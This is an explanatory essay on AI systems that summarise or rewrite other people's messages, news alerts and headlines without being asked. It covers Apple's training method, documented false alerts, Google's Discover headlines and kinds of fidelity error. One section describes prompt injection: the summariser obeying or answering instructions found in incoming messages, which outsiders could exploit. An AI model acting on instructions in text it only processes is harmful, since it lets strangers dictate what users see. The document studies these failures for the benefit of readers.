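# Fidelity duties for unsolicited AI rewrites of other people's messages

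## What an unsolicited rewrite is and how a phone makes one

Phones and mail programs now use AI to shorten or rephrase messages that other people wrote, and they show the result in place of the original. Will Sattelberg describes an example in 9to5Google's *Google Pixel's notification summaries are better than the iPhone's*. Late in 2025, his fiancée texted him that the pie she was baking would be done within the hour, in case he wanted her to run to the store. His Google Pixel 10 showed a shorter version in the notification, which by his count saved 23 characters. It kept her "I", so the alert still sounded like her.

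That line is an unsolicited rewrite, a version of someone else's text that an AI has shortened or rephrased without the reader asking. The sender is whoever wrote the original, here the fiancée, but it could also be a bank, a school or a newspaper that sends out alerts. The reader receives the message and sees the rewrite. The maker, here Google, builds the assistant and decides when it rewrites. The sender normally never sees the rewrite, and neither does the maker if the model runs on the phone itself. Only the reader could catch a mistake, and the reader may not have looked at the original.

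This raises the question of a fidelity duty, an obligation to represent a sender's message without materially changing what it conveys. A change is material if it would alter what a reasonable reader believes or does. Cutting 23 characters from a text about a pie was not a material change, but it would have been if the shortened line had read "Pie is done, going to the store".

### Where the definition stops

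A text is an unsolicited rewrite when someone other than the reader wrote the source, the reader made no request about that particular text, the new wording appears in place of the original, and the reader reads it at a glance, often on a lock screen.

Apple's summaries replace text from the messages themselves. In its iOS 18 guide to Messages, Apple tells owners that they can turn summaries off to see the most recent message in each conversation instead. In Mail on the Mac, turning summaries off brings back the first lines of the latest message. Apple promotes notification summaries in iOS 27 as a way to make "long or stacked notifications" easier to take in quickly. Stacked notifications are several alerts from one app or conversation that the phone groups together, often with one line to cover them all.

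A summary that the reader requests differs from an unsolicited one, even when both cover the same email. According to Apple's *Check your email in Mail on iPhone*, Mail automatically shows a short summary under each email in the inbox, but it shows a summary at the top of an opened email only after the reader taps a button. A reader who taps the button has chosen one email, knows that a summary is coming and has the full text on the same screen.

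Truncation is older and cruder. Mail shows two lines of each email by default and can show up to five. Truncation can mislead, for example by cutting the text just before "unless", but every word shown is the sender's and the reader can see that the text breaks off.

Ranking changes which messages a reader notices but not their wording. Apple's priority notifications, which move to the top of the stack, work this way. So does the Notification Organizer described in Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications*, which sorts alerts into categories such as promotions and news. Ranking can still harm a sender, because nobody reads an alert that sinks far enough.

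Translation, which Apple offers live in Messages, falls outside the definition even though it replaces the sender's words. It is meant to convey the whole message, and its usual reader could not have used the original. Writing help also falls outside the definition, because it drafts or edits a person's own outgoing text. One example is Write with Siri, a new feature in the Apple release notes reprinted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. The sender can reject the draft before anyone else sees it, and once it is sent, the words are the sender's even if Siri wrote them.

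Some cases are hard to classify. Voicemail summaries start from speech, but they count as rewrites because the speech is somebody's message and a reader who relies on the summary may never listen to it. iOS 27 also merges related alerts from household devices into a single notification in Apple's Home app. These alerts have no human sender whose meaning could be distorted, but a merged notification could still mislead a reader into thinking that a door is locked. The same release writes descriptions of clips from home security cameras, but there it has no text to rewrite.

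### The reader who said yes once

"Unsolicited" doesn't seem to fit the summaries Sattelberg got, because Google's feature is off by default and he would have had to switch it on.

But he asked for the summaries before the messages existed. A person at a settings screen can't know which future texts will be better shortened. During Sattelberg's week with the feature, a friend who was discussing Friendsgiving plans with him accidentally sent him a text meant for a co-worker. He spotted the mistake immediately in the original, but the summary blended the text into a round-up of the conversation, which made the mistake harder to see. He probably wouldn't have asked for a summary of that message if given the choice.

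A rewrite is unsolicited when the reader didn't ask for that particular message to be rewritten, even if they once accepted rewrites in general. The sender never agreed to anything. This definition leaves open whether a general setting counts as consent and whether it reduces the maker's duty. An owner who picked three chat apps from a list has surely agreed to more than one whose phone added the feature in an overnight update.

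### Which features start switched on

The number of readers like that second owner depends on the software version, and secondary accounts contradict one another. Apple calls its AI features Apple Intelligence. Until 2026, one main switch controlled them all, with separate switches beneath it for notifications, Messages and Mail.

In iOS 18.1 and 18.2, Apple Intelligence stayed off unless owners agreed to turn it on when prompted. 9to5Mac, quoting Apple's notes for developers, reported that iOS 18.3 would turn it on automatically during setup. Owners could still turn it off afterwards, which may be why Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* could call the system "entirely optional" up to that point. However, it would stay on for owners who never checked the setting.

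Apple's guides are clear that with Apple Intelligence on, summaries in Messages and Mail appear without further action. They are much less clear about whether notification summaries are also on by default. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*, which covers iOS 18, describes what the phone does once the owner turns on Summarize Notifications, and the iOS 27 guide gives steps for turning it on and then choosing apps. These directions suggest that the setting is off by default, but neither guide states the default. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reports that it is on by default for every app with permission to send notifications, which Apple's directions don't rule out.

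After false alerts appeared under the BBC's name, Apple stopped summarising alerts from news apps for months. These summaries returned in the iOS 26 beta, and iDownloadBlog took them to be on by default again. According to 9to5Mac's more detailed account, the phone shows a prompt about news apps during setup and another later, on a group of summarised news alerts, about whether to continue. News summaries also gained the caption "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", in addition to the italics that mark summaries from any app.

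iOS 27 came out on 14 September 2026, and with it Apple made Apple Intelligence "automatically available" on eligible devices as part of the operating system. A day later the security researcher Will Dormann (2026) reported that the general switch had gone. Owners who had turned Apple Intelligence off, he wrote, would find its features on again after upgrading. He found one way to turn a feature off, through the Screen Time restrictions, where an owner can disallow Siri's "Writing Assistance", and said he had no idea whether any relevant settings existed elsewhere. Notification summaries do keep their own switch in iOS 27. Dormann's post doesn't settle whether the upgrade resets that one too.

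Google was more cautious when it introduced summaries of longer chats in its *November Pixel Drop*, leaving them off by default and limiting them to English and to messaging apps. The phone skips short texts and summarizes only after the screen has been off for a moment. A sparkle icon marks each summary, which the reader can tap or expand to see the full thread. However, 9to5Google's *Pixel AI Notification Summaries start rolling out* found that turning the feature on applies it to every chat app until the owner excludes some.

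| Rewrite | Where it runs now | Starting position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages: line under a conversation | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Vision Pro | On with Apple Intelligence | Apple |
| Mail: line under an email | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Vision Pro | On with Apple Intelligence | Apple |
| Apple notifications, long or stacked | The same devices and Apple Watch | Apple states none; on, by one account | Apple, iDownloadBlog |
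| Apple notifications from news apps | Returned in the iOS 26 beta | The phone asks at setup | 9to5Mac |
| Pixel notifications from chat apps | Pixel 9 and 10, except the A-series | Off | Google |

### How Apple trained a phone to summarise

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), Apple's technical report on the models behind the first release, describes the method. Apple starts with a language model of about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This is small for a language model because it has to run on the phone. Apple then compresses the model from the usual 16 bits per parameter to an average of 3.7, which by simple arithmetic shrinks it from around 5.5 gigabytes to around 1.3. Compression lowers quality somewhat, but Apple reports recovering the loss with a small add-on trained on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

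The compressed model could already summarise in a general way, but it did not reliably follow the specifications that Apple had drawn up with its design teams for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. So Apple trained a further add-on, called an adapter, for this job. An adapter is a set of small modules that plug into the model's layers and change its behaviour without changing its original parameters. It typically takes up tens of megabytes, and the phone can load the summary adapter when needed and swap in another for a different task.

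An adapter learns from examples that pair a source text with the summary the model should give. For source texts, Apple used emails, messages and notifications from public datasets, vendors and inside the company, and it removed user information from the vendor and in-house material. The summaries came from a larger Apple model that runs on servers, so the phone's model largely learns to summarize as the larger one does.

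Apple trained on only some of what the bigger model wrote. It first applied mechanical rules for things such as length, formatting, voice and point of view, so the distant third person that Sattelberg of 9to5Google found "cold" in Apple's summaries was probably deliberate. Apple then used other models to screen for subtler faults, especially summaries that the source did not entail. A source entails a summary if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the summary. The screening cut the pool of examples by an order of magnitude.

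An entailment filter is better at catching invented details than omissions. In an invented example, the text "Dinner's at eight, and please don't bring anything with nuts, Sam is allergic" entails "Dinner is at eight". A summary with only those words would pass the filter but omit the allergy warning, and Sam could end up in hospital. Apple (2024) acknowledges in a companion overview that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details in ways that are undesirable." The filters also apply only to the training examples. They influence what the adapter learns, but they don't check the summary a phone later writes of a given message.

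When a long message or a stack of messages arrives, the phone runs the text through the model and adapter to produce a new line that summarizes it. The summary is abstractive, meaning the model composes its own wording instead of copying words from the source, as an extractive summary would. On an iPhone 15 Pro, Apple measured about 0.6 milliseconds per input token and 30 output tokens a second. At those speeds, processing a 100-token message and generating a 15-token summary takes a little over half a second. This speed and the absence of server costs help explain why a maker would run the process on every long message without waiting for a request.

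### Messages that the model obeys

During this work, Apple found that its small model tended to follow instructions or answer questions in a message instead of summarising them, a fault that matters a good deal when the text comes from strangers. If someone's sister writes, "Can you pick up Dad at six?", a good summary would be "She wants you to pick up Dad at six." A model with this fault might instead display "Yes, I can pick him up at six" under her name.

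The problem arises because a language model receives its maker's instructions and the outside text as one run of tokens, and its general training has rewarded it for helping with whatever looks like a request. Apple classifies the problem as prompt injection, a term security researchers mostly use for attacks in which an outsider deliberately plants the instruction. Unsolicited rewrites are open to such attacks, since anyone who can text a phone can try to dictate what its assistant displays. But the problem can also occur without an attacker, because ordinary correspondence consists largely of questions and requests.

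Apple responded with more training. It used simple rules of thumb to find a large set of texts containing questions or instructions, had the server model, which did not show the same behaviour, summarise them, and added the results to the adapter's training examples. These examples teach the adapter to report a question. However, the fix relies on training and does not separate the message from the maker's instructions. Alongside the fix, Apple published no figure for how often the model showed the behaviour before or after it.

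### The models of 2026

In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of its models, built in collaboration with Google, including two that run on the device. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, kept in the phone's flash storage, and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. It runs only on Apple's most capable hardware. Apple reports clear gains over the 2025 models in general text quality, but it does not specify which model writes lock-screen summaries, or whether the summarisation adapter, the entailment filter and the training against embedded instructions carried over. It is therefore unclear how closely the 2024 recipe describes a current iPhone.

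## False news alerts and headlines, 2024 to 2026

Most of the public evidence about bad rewrites comes from news alerts, because a publisher keeps the original text, sees its own name beside the rewrite, and employs people who notice the difference and write about it. A private person whose message is rewritten wrongly has none of those advantages. The two episodes documented well enough to follow are Apple's notification summaries, from November 2024, and the AI headlines Google began testing in its news feed a year later.

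### Apple's false alerts

On 21 November 2024 an iPhone condensed three New York Times alerts into a single line that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, but nobody had arrested him. A journalist at the American investigative newsroom ProPublica pointed out the mistake on the social network Bluesky. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* includes a screenshot of the summary, with the caveat that the BBC could not verify it independently. The New York Times declined to comment.

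By then, a false alert had also appeared under the BBC's name. Within days of Apple Intelligence reaching British iPhones in December 2024, it produced an alert that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The rest of the alert, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. The faulty step is harder to identify than in the Netanyahu case because, according to heise's *False information from Apple Intelligence*, the wording of the original headline was unclear. One guess is that the model put the suspect in the victim's place.

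The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. The following Wednesday, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called on Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, who runs RSF's technology desk, argued that facts "can't be decided by a roll of the dice", in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Apple faces criticism after shockingly bad Apple Intelligence headline errors*. This argument is too broad as an objection to AI summaries in general, since the same process produced the accurate items about Syria and South Korea. His other complaint was harder to answer, that Apple was attaching false information to the name of a news outlet that hadn't written it, which would damage the outlet's credibility.

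Some of the errors involved a single word. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary its author received about a "vaccine lawyer" who was helping to pick health officials. The story was about an anti-vaccine lawyer, so dropping "anti-" reversed his position on vaccines. Another headline said that the comedian Nikki Glaser had "killed" as host of the Golden Globes. According to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*, the summary said she had been killed at the ceremony, apparently a misreading of the word.

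On Friday 3 January 2025 the BBC found two more false alerts. One, shown to some users of the BBC News app during the day, read "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final the night before, but the final was not until that evening. He did go on to win it, but the alert had misreported the story it summarised, and anyone who believed it had no reason to watch the final.

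The other alert, from the BBC Sport app, correctly had Littler facing Michael van Gerwen in the final, but continued, "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish. The source appeared to be a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is openly gay, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. The summary kept the sport, nationality and subject but replaced the person with Nadal. His name may have come from another alert in the stack or from the model's training, but the screenshot doesn't show which. This is arguably the worst of the errors, because it harmed someone who was neither sender nor reader and who might not have learned of it.

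Stacking made these errors more likely. When a phone has one line for three stories, each story gets only a few words. The Netanyahu story got two, the Mangione story four and the Littler story six. News alerts also have little padding to cut, because an editor has already reduced the article to mostly names, verbs and the qualifiers that keep the verbs accurate. "Warrant" and "semi-final" are short words, and a model generating a brief summary can drop either and still produce a fluent line.

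### Apple's reply and the withdrawal

Apple first acknowledged the problem on Monday 6 January, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). In a statement reprinted by 9to5Mac, Apple promised an update within weeks that would "further clarify when the text being displayed is summarization" and encouraged users to report unexpected summaries. A BBC spokesperson replied that the summaries did not reflect the BBC's content and in some cases completely contradicted it. Clearer labelling would have shown readers who was responsible for the Nadal alert, but it would not have made the claim about Nadal accurate.

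Apple's promise drew more criticism, and the errors continued. By then, journalists and others on social media had also reported faulty summaries of Sky News and the Washington Post. Geoffrey Fowler, the Post's technology columnist, publicised the last error before Apple suspended its summaries of news alerts.

Ten days after its first statement, Apple switched off summaries for the "News & Entertainment" category in the test versions of iOS 18.3. According to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), these versions also put summaries from other apps in italics, added a warning in Settings that the feature was a beta and could make errors, and let users turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen.

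The BBC welcomed the pause, but RSF's Berthier said the feature should not return "until there is zero risk it will publish inaccurate headlines", according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. No summariser or human sub-editor can meet that standard. It would have been more useful to demand that Apple publish a maximum error rate and stay below it, but nobody seems to have done so.

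The withdrawal also covered only the summaries that had drawn complaints, although the fault was not limited to them. Summaries of personal and work messages continued, and the same kind of model was writing them.

Apple had expected some errors, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, had conceded the previous June that results might fall "short of 100%". The built-in instructions to the model reportedly included the sentences "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." Such an instruction may influence a model's output, but it adds no check of the finished summary against the source. AppleInsider reported both details and added that Apple does not actively monitor what users see on their devices. This is good for privacy, but it also meant that Apple was poorly placed to find out how often its summaries were wrong.

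### Screenshots without a denominator

Nobody has published an error rate for these alerts. Apple has a channel for user reports but has not disclosed how many it received. Publishers couldn't count the errors either, because they never see the summaries. BBC News thought most people's summaries were probably unique, since each depends on which alerts have piled up on a device. Errors are also hard to reproduce for this reason, and heise's *Threat to journalism* explains that the model may write something else when the stack holds different messages, or simply on another run. Of the Mangione alert, heise said only that it appeared on "at least one iPhone".

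The remaining evidence is a collection of screenshots. The four alerts about Netanyahu, Mangione, Littler and Nadal contained eleven items, four of them false. People shared these screenshots because they contained a false item, so 36 per cent is not an estimate of the overall error rate. Many other false summaries go unshared, because a reader who believes a false alert has no reason to take a screenshot of it. The screenshots therefore establish that several kinds of error appeared under well-known names, and they give a minimum number of errors, but they don't show whether one summary in fifty was wrong or one in five thousand.

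In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, the journalist Ryan Christoffel recalled seeing about one inaccurate summary a week under iOS 18, across all his apps. He did not count the summaries he received, so his error rate is unknown. One error a week would be 1 in 140 if he received twenty summaries a day, or 1 in 35 if he received five. He could also notice only the errors that looked odd or that he happened to check against the original.

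### The return in iOS 26

Apple restored news summaries in the fourth beta of iOS 26, in July 2025. Users choosing which kinds of app to summarise saw a warning in red text under the news category: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

Apple was unusually blunt for a maker in telling readers that its product might materially change what publishers had written. It left them to check by tapping the stack to see the original alerts. But readers who check every summary save no time, a complaint Pixel Envy had already published in December. Those who don't check have only a warning from a settings screen to go on. For *Apple Intelligence news summaries are back, with a big red disclaimer*, Cunningham (2025) asked Apple what it had improved and got no specifics. He concluded that the fix consisted of warning people to expect mistakes and letting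 them turn the feature off.

The BBC had asked Apple not to bring the summaries back, according to heise's *AI summaries reactivated*. An early summary from the test version was odd but true, reducing five stories from Apple's own news app to three phrases, including "Cannabis smells everywhere" and "smell and age intelligence". heise attributed the problem to too little input, since the phone shortens a text that is already short without opening the article behind it. Apple could in principle let the model read the article, but heise thought this would be hard to reconcile with the company's approach to privacy.

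After the public release in September, no new Mangione alert appeared. Christoffel looked for reports of trouble a month later and found none, even though many more people now owned a phone that could run the feature. He also couldn't recall an error on his own phone since the summaries had returned. This is weak evidence of improvement. At his old rate of one error a week, he should have seen about eight in two months, and chance alone would rarely reduce that to zero, but he may have become less watchful.

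The scandals might also have stopped for other reasons. News summaries now carried a caption naming Apple Intelligence as their author, so a false one looked less like the BBC's work and gave the BBC less to complain about. The people who saw them had kept the feature on after a red warning, and may have been slower to take offence. Nobody outside Apple knows how many owners declined, so the growth in capable phones doesn't show that more people were reading news summaries. A second round of false AI headlines is also less newsworthy than the first. Most likely, the summaries improved and fewer people were looking for mistakes or had reason to publicise them, but the lack of scandals doesn't show how much each contributed.

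The only tests for which the total number of summaries is known give some reason for caution. In February 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, a study of the model that runs on Apple's devices. AI Forensics wrote 900 short texts that were deliberately ambiguous about which of two people a statement applied to. In 15 per cent of cases the summary attributed the statement to one of them anyway. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model a third of the size, did so in 6 per cent. In one example, reproduced in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the text said that one of two clients had tested positive for something but did not specify which client, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client. In a larger set of more than 70,000 texts, each with two professions and an ambiguous pronoun, 77 per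 cent of summaries assigned the pronoun to one person.

The finding matters for news because attaching a fact to the wrong person is roughly what happened to Nadal. But AI Forensics made its texts ambiguous on purpose and reached the model through the tools that Apple gives to app developers, so the 15 per cent figure doesn't measure how often real alerts are false. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* reports that AI Forensics acknowledges real notifications may be worded differently. It is also unclear whether the developer tools apply the adapter that Apple trained for lock-screen summaries. AI Forensics did run 200 real BBC headlines through the model, but it was testing whether the summaries kept women's first names more often than men's (they did, by 80 per cent to 69), and nobody checked how many of the summaries were true.

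iOS 27 brought the new on-device models in September 2026 and, with them, no published figure for accuracy on news. Lane (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, writing shortly before the release for Courier, a company that sells notification software, points out that Apple never claimed to have fixed the accuracy of summaries. Apple's own tests found that people preferred the new model's answers to the old one's more than twice as often. This is encouraging about quality in general. It doesn't amount to an error count, because a person comparing two fluent lines may well prefer the false one.

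Lane also points out that Apple gives senders no way to mark an alert as one that the phone must show unaltered. Lane advises them to write literal, self-contained alerts and avoid wordplay. That would have prevented the false alert about Nikki Glaser, but it would have helped less with the one about Netanyahu, because "arrest warrant" is already literal.

### Google's headlines in Discover

Google's case began a year after Apple's and had the opposite outcome. Discover is the article feed that appears when the owner of a Google Pixel or Samsung Galaxy phone swipes right from the home screen. In early December 2025, *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (Hollister, 2025) reported in The Verge that Google was replacing publishers' headlines in Discover with AI-written ones of about four words.

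The originals in these cases are public, so readers can compare them with the AI versions. Several of the affected outlets printed both, including PC Gamer in *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* and 9to5Google in *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*. The wording of the graphics-card headline below comes from The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*.

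| Publisher's headline (some shortened) | Google's headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, on Valve's new games machine: "don't expect it to be priced like one [a console]" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | A warning about a future price became news of a price |
| Wccftech: AMD card "Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | One shop's sales became a general victory |
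| 9to5Google: "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | No gain became a loss |
| PC Gamer: "Baldur's Gate 3 players discover how to build an army of unkillable kids" | "BG3 players exploit children" | The clues that this happens inside a game nearly vanished |
| The Verge: "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" | "Microsoft developers using AI" | An explanation became a truism |
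| Hyundai and Kia's "US market share reaches a new record" | "Hyundai, Kia gain share" | Duller, but nothing false |

The Steam Machine headline combines two of the faults in Apple's alerts. The model dropped the negative in "don't expect" and reported an event that had not yet happened, since Valve had not announced a price. The AMD headline omits the phrase "on popular German retailer", which limited the claim, so it would mislead readers even though each of its words has some support in the source.

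Google told Hollister that the screenshots showed "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users", and that the new design "changes the placement of existing headlines". That description doesn't fit the table, because "Steam Machine price revealed" was a new headline rather than an existing one that Google had moved. The publisher's name appeared beside the headline from the start, but readers saw the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" only after tapping "See more". Publishers also objected, as PC Gamer explained, that Google itself warns them against misleading headlines and can remove them from the feed if they break its Discover rules.

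For a few weeks, Google seemed to stop replacing headlines. The Verge's short post *Google's AI news bot is still confused* reported that the original headlines were back, with AI text alongside them, but that some of that text belonged to other stories.

In January 2026 Google called the AI headlines a feature. *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026) prints the company's statement in full. In it, Google described the feature as an overview of topics that several websites had covered. It wrote that the headline drew on many sites and was "not a rewrite of an individual article headline", and that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction".

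The week before, Discover had shown Hollister the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", with a link to a PCMag article. The article, by Jim Fisher, mentioned that claim in order to deny it. The Commerce Department had dropped its plan to restrict imported drones, but only because action by the Federal Communications Commission had made the plan redundant. Fisher also warned that other outlets' headlines on the subject were misleading. If Google did base its headline on a range of sites, it may have taken the error from one of those outlets and attached it to the article that refuted it.

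Google's defence is partly accurate but doesn't help much. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) describes cards with up to three icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11" at the top. Tapping the AI headline opens an AI summary, but the large picture comes from the first outlet named and opens that outlet's article. A reader could easily take the headline for that outlet's own. Drawing on several sites also means the model can mix stories up. Hollister found a headline about a 3D display company called Leia that led to an article about a different company, and 9to5Google found a headline describing another product on an article about an Anker power bank.

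User satisfaction is a poor test of whether these alerts and headlines are accurate, because someone who believes a false headline saying the drone ban is over may be perfectly satisfied with it. Google gave no accuracy figure, and Hollister did not know how widely the headlines appeared, so an error rate can't be calculated for Discover, as it can't for Apple's alerts.

### The test in Search, and Discover since April

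In March 2026 The Verge found that Google had rewritten headlines in ordinary search results. One of its writers had tried an AI tool sold for cheating "on everything" and reported that it "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened the headline to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which omitted the verdict and read almost like an advertisement. Another headline had joked that Microsoft's way of rebranding its Copilot assistant was typical of the company, and Google replaced it with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

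Google had changed titles in search results for years. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis in which Google had altered 61 per cent of more than 80,000 page titles, and a follow-up in which the figure was 76 per cent. These figures include all altered titles, whether or not the change introduced an error. The older system chose from text already on or linked to the page, but the Copilot headline used a phrase that the article did not contain. Neither rewrite carried a notice that Google had changed the title.

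Google called the test "small and narrow". In April it told the Columbia Journalism Review that it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026). Publishers had reason to be wary, because the "small" experiment in Discover had become a feature within about seven weeks.

Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that by late June Google had sporadically begun to replace article links in Discover with AI-written posts summarising related stories. Nicola Agius, who manages search and Discover traffic for the British publisher Reach, found one that grouped fourteen outlets' coverage of Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. One outlet had written about her outfit, another about a dig at Ben Affleck, and another about her relationship with her daughter, and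 the summary did not fit all of them. Agius could open only the main publisher's article. Google later replied that readers could see every link by tapping the cluster of related stories at the bottom.

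## What a faithful rewrite must preserve

A newspaper can compare a phone's summary of its alert with the alert it sent. With a private message, the comparison depends on a reader opening the original, noticing that the summary differs, and finding the difference funny or painful enough to post. Many people have posted such screenshots since October 2024, and the screenshots show most of the ways a short summary can go wrong. Sorting these errors is easier after separating some qualities that people tend to group together when they call a summary "accurate".

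### Faithfulness, factuality, completeness and tone

A rewrite is faithful if the source supports everything a reader would take from the rewrite. This can be tested by splitting the rewrite into separate claims and checking whether the source entails each one, as Apple did to screen its training examples. A single unsupported claim makes the rewrite unfaithful. The source includes the message's context, because a reader needs the date to interpret "tomorrow" and may need the previous three messages to know who "she" is.

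Factuality is agreement with the world, which is different from faithfulness to the message. Suppose a friend texts that the last train leaves at 11.40, when it really leaves at 11.10. A faithful summary would keep the wrong time. Changing it to 11.10 would make the summary true but unfaithful, and the reader needs to know that the friend has the wrong time and is about to miss the train. In a real case, Luke Littler appeared as darts champion in an iPhone alert before he had played the final. The alert became true when he won that evening, but it was still unfaithful to its source.

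Completeness is the degree to which a rewrite keeps what matters in the source. No summary keeps everything, and what matters depends on the reader. In Android Authority's *Apple's notification summaries are the worst game of telephone ever* (2025), a journalist at the CES trade show in Las Vegas describes a group chat that colleagues used to arrange lunches and share the locations of coffee shops with fast Wi-Fi. When he checked his iPhone after a meeting to see where everyone was, he would find a summary such as "Analysts are insufferable". Somebody had presumably written that, but it didn't help him find lunch.

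A rewrite can be unfaithful even if it only deletes words. If a message has the form "A and B", a rewrite that keeps only A is incomplete but still faithful, since anyone who accepts both accepts A. But A doesn't follow from "not A", "almost A", "perhaps A" or "A unless B", so a model that cuts any of these down to A attributes a claim to the sender that they didn't make.

Tone is the manner of a message, whether warm, curt, furious or stiffly polite. A rewrite can keep every claim but lose the tone. Often this does no harm, but sometimes tone is the only evidence of what the sender meant, as when someone who is upset replies "Fine."

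### Who, how much and whether it happened

The same journalist had sent a friend a clip of the footballer Trinity Rodman talking about her father, Dennis Rodman. The friend replied that Trinity looked surprisingly like the actress Zendaya. Apple's summary was "Trinity Rodman appeared on podcast; surprised to learn he is Zendaya's dad." The podcast, the surprise, Zendaya and a father all came from the conversation, but the model had connected them wrongly. The exchange had lasted only about five minutes, so the error wasn't caused by a long thread.

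Other additions have no visible source. Two of the journalist's colleagues had been discussing how to register as an organ donor and why it is vital to list an emergency contact. The phone turned this into a summary about abortion, a word neither of them had used, though it got the emergency contact right.

For numbers, the best examples come from a blogger who collected three bad email summaries within a few days. In One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues*, a book order for $4.27 became an order for $427 that had shipped. The email had printed the price in a style that people easily read as dollars and cents, probably with small raised cents and no decimal point. If so, the model may have received the plain characters "$427" and copied them correctly. The summary would then match the text the model processed but not the email as a person would see it. A summary should be judged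 against what a person would see, because the sender laid out the price for somebody looking at a screen.

The blogger's next example was a receipt for two electric-bike rides at $1.28 and $1.17, with a total of $2.45. The summary treated the total as the price of a third ride and gave the sum of all three figures as $5.89, when it is $4.90. The third email was a doctor's bill with a "new balance" owing, which the summary described as a balance with New Balance, the maker of running shoes.

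Relative dates carry a similar risk. "Tomorrow" in a text sent at 11:50 p.m. means today by the time the reader wakes up, and a one-line summary of several alerts may no longer show when each message arrived.

Some errors concern whether something happened. A man whose family had a tree growing into their septic tank received the summary "House flooded, water stopped draining, prevented further damage". According to the Daily Dot, his father had caught the problem in time and the house had not flooded. "It just almost did," the man explained. Dropping "almost" can reverse the meaning of a message, just as dropping "not" would.

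In a more painful example of the opposite error, an iPhone owner searching an inbox for details of a relative's funeral found a summary that described the relative as "critically ill", TechIssuesToday reported. The owner had reluctantly turned summaries back on after an update.

A rewrite must preserve the sender's degree of certainty just as carefully, though an error here is less likely to go viral because the result looks ordinary. If someone texts "I think I turned the oven off" and the phone displays "Oven is off", the recipient won't know that the oven may need checking.

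### Jokes, apologies and the end of a relationship

People use messages to ask, joke, threaten, apologise and promise, as well as to state facts. A rewrite can keep the subject of a message but change which of these the sender was doing. Apple's small model did this when it answered questions instead of reporting them. A rewrite can spoil an apology just as easily. If it shortens "Sorry, I should have called" to "Should have called", the result can read as a reproach.

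In the best-known case, a joke posted on 25 October 2024, a man using the name Schmidt shared his mother's text, "That hike almost killed me!", with a screenshot of Apple's summary. TechSpot reproduces the post, which gathered over 13 million impressions, and TrendWatching's *Apple's AI summaries* describes the summary as reporting an attempted suicide. The summary kept "almost" in a sense, since an attempted suicide leaves the person alive, but it didn't convey that she was exaggerating, and it changed the cause from the hike to the mother herself.

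TechSpot relates a similar case from CNET. Someone wrote that a personal trainer "killed" them, and the summary was "Trainer allegedly killed, need to go to the hospital." The summary made the trainer the victim instead of the killer and added "allegedly", a word from crime reporting, to a complaint about exercise.

The loss of emotional tone is harder to judge. In October 2024 Nick Spreen, an app developer in New York, posted a screenshot of Apple Intelligence's summary of his girlfriend's break-up texts: "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment." The post drew more than four million views before he deleted it, according to Shibu's *'Unreal and Dystopian'*. Spreen gave Ars Technica only the gist of the texts, in a remark that the Latin Times reprints. By his account, she wrote that she couldn't believe what he had just done, that "we're done", and that she wanted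 her things.

Compared with that paraphrase, the summary kept two of the three things she wrote. It omitted her accusation, and so lost her reason for leaving, which was something he had just done, as well as her tone. It also replaced "We're done", the words that ended the relationship, with "No longer in a relationship", which is how a form or a profile page would record something already over. Spreen said the distance "wasn't a bad thing", but that more than anything the experience "felt unreal and dystopian".

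### What the sender left open

Senders leave details out on purpose, or because the reader already knows them, or because the senders don't know them. When a model fills such a gap, the sender appears to have made a claim they never made. The best evidence on how often this happens is AI Forensics' February 2026 audit of Apple's on-device model, which found that the model guessed in 77 per cent of one set of texts and 15 per cent of another.

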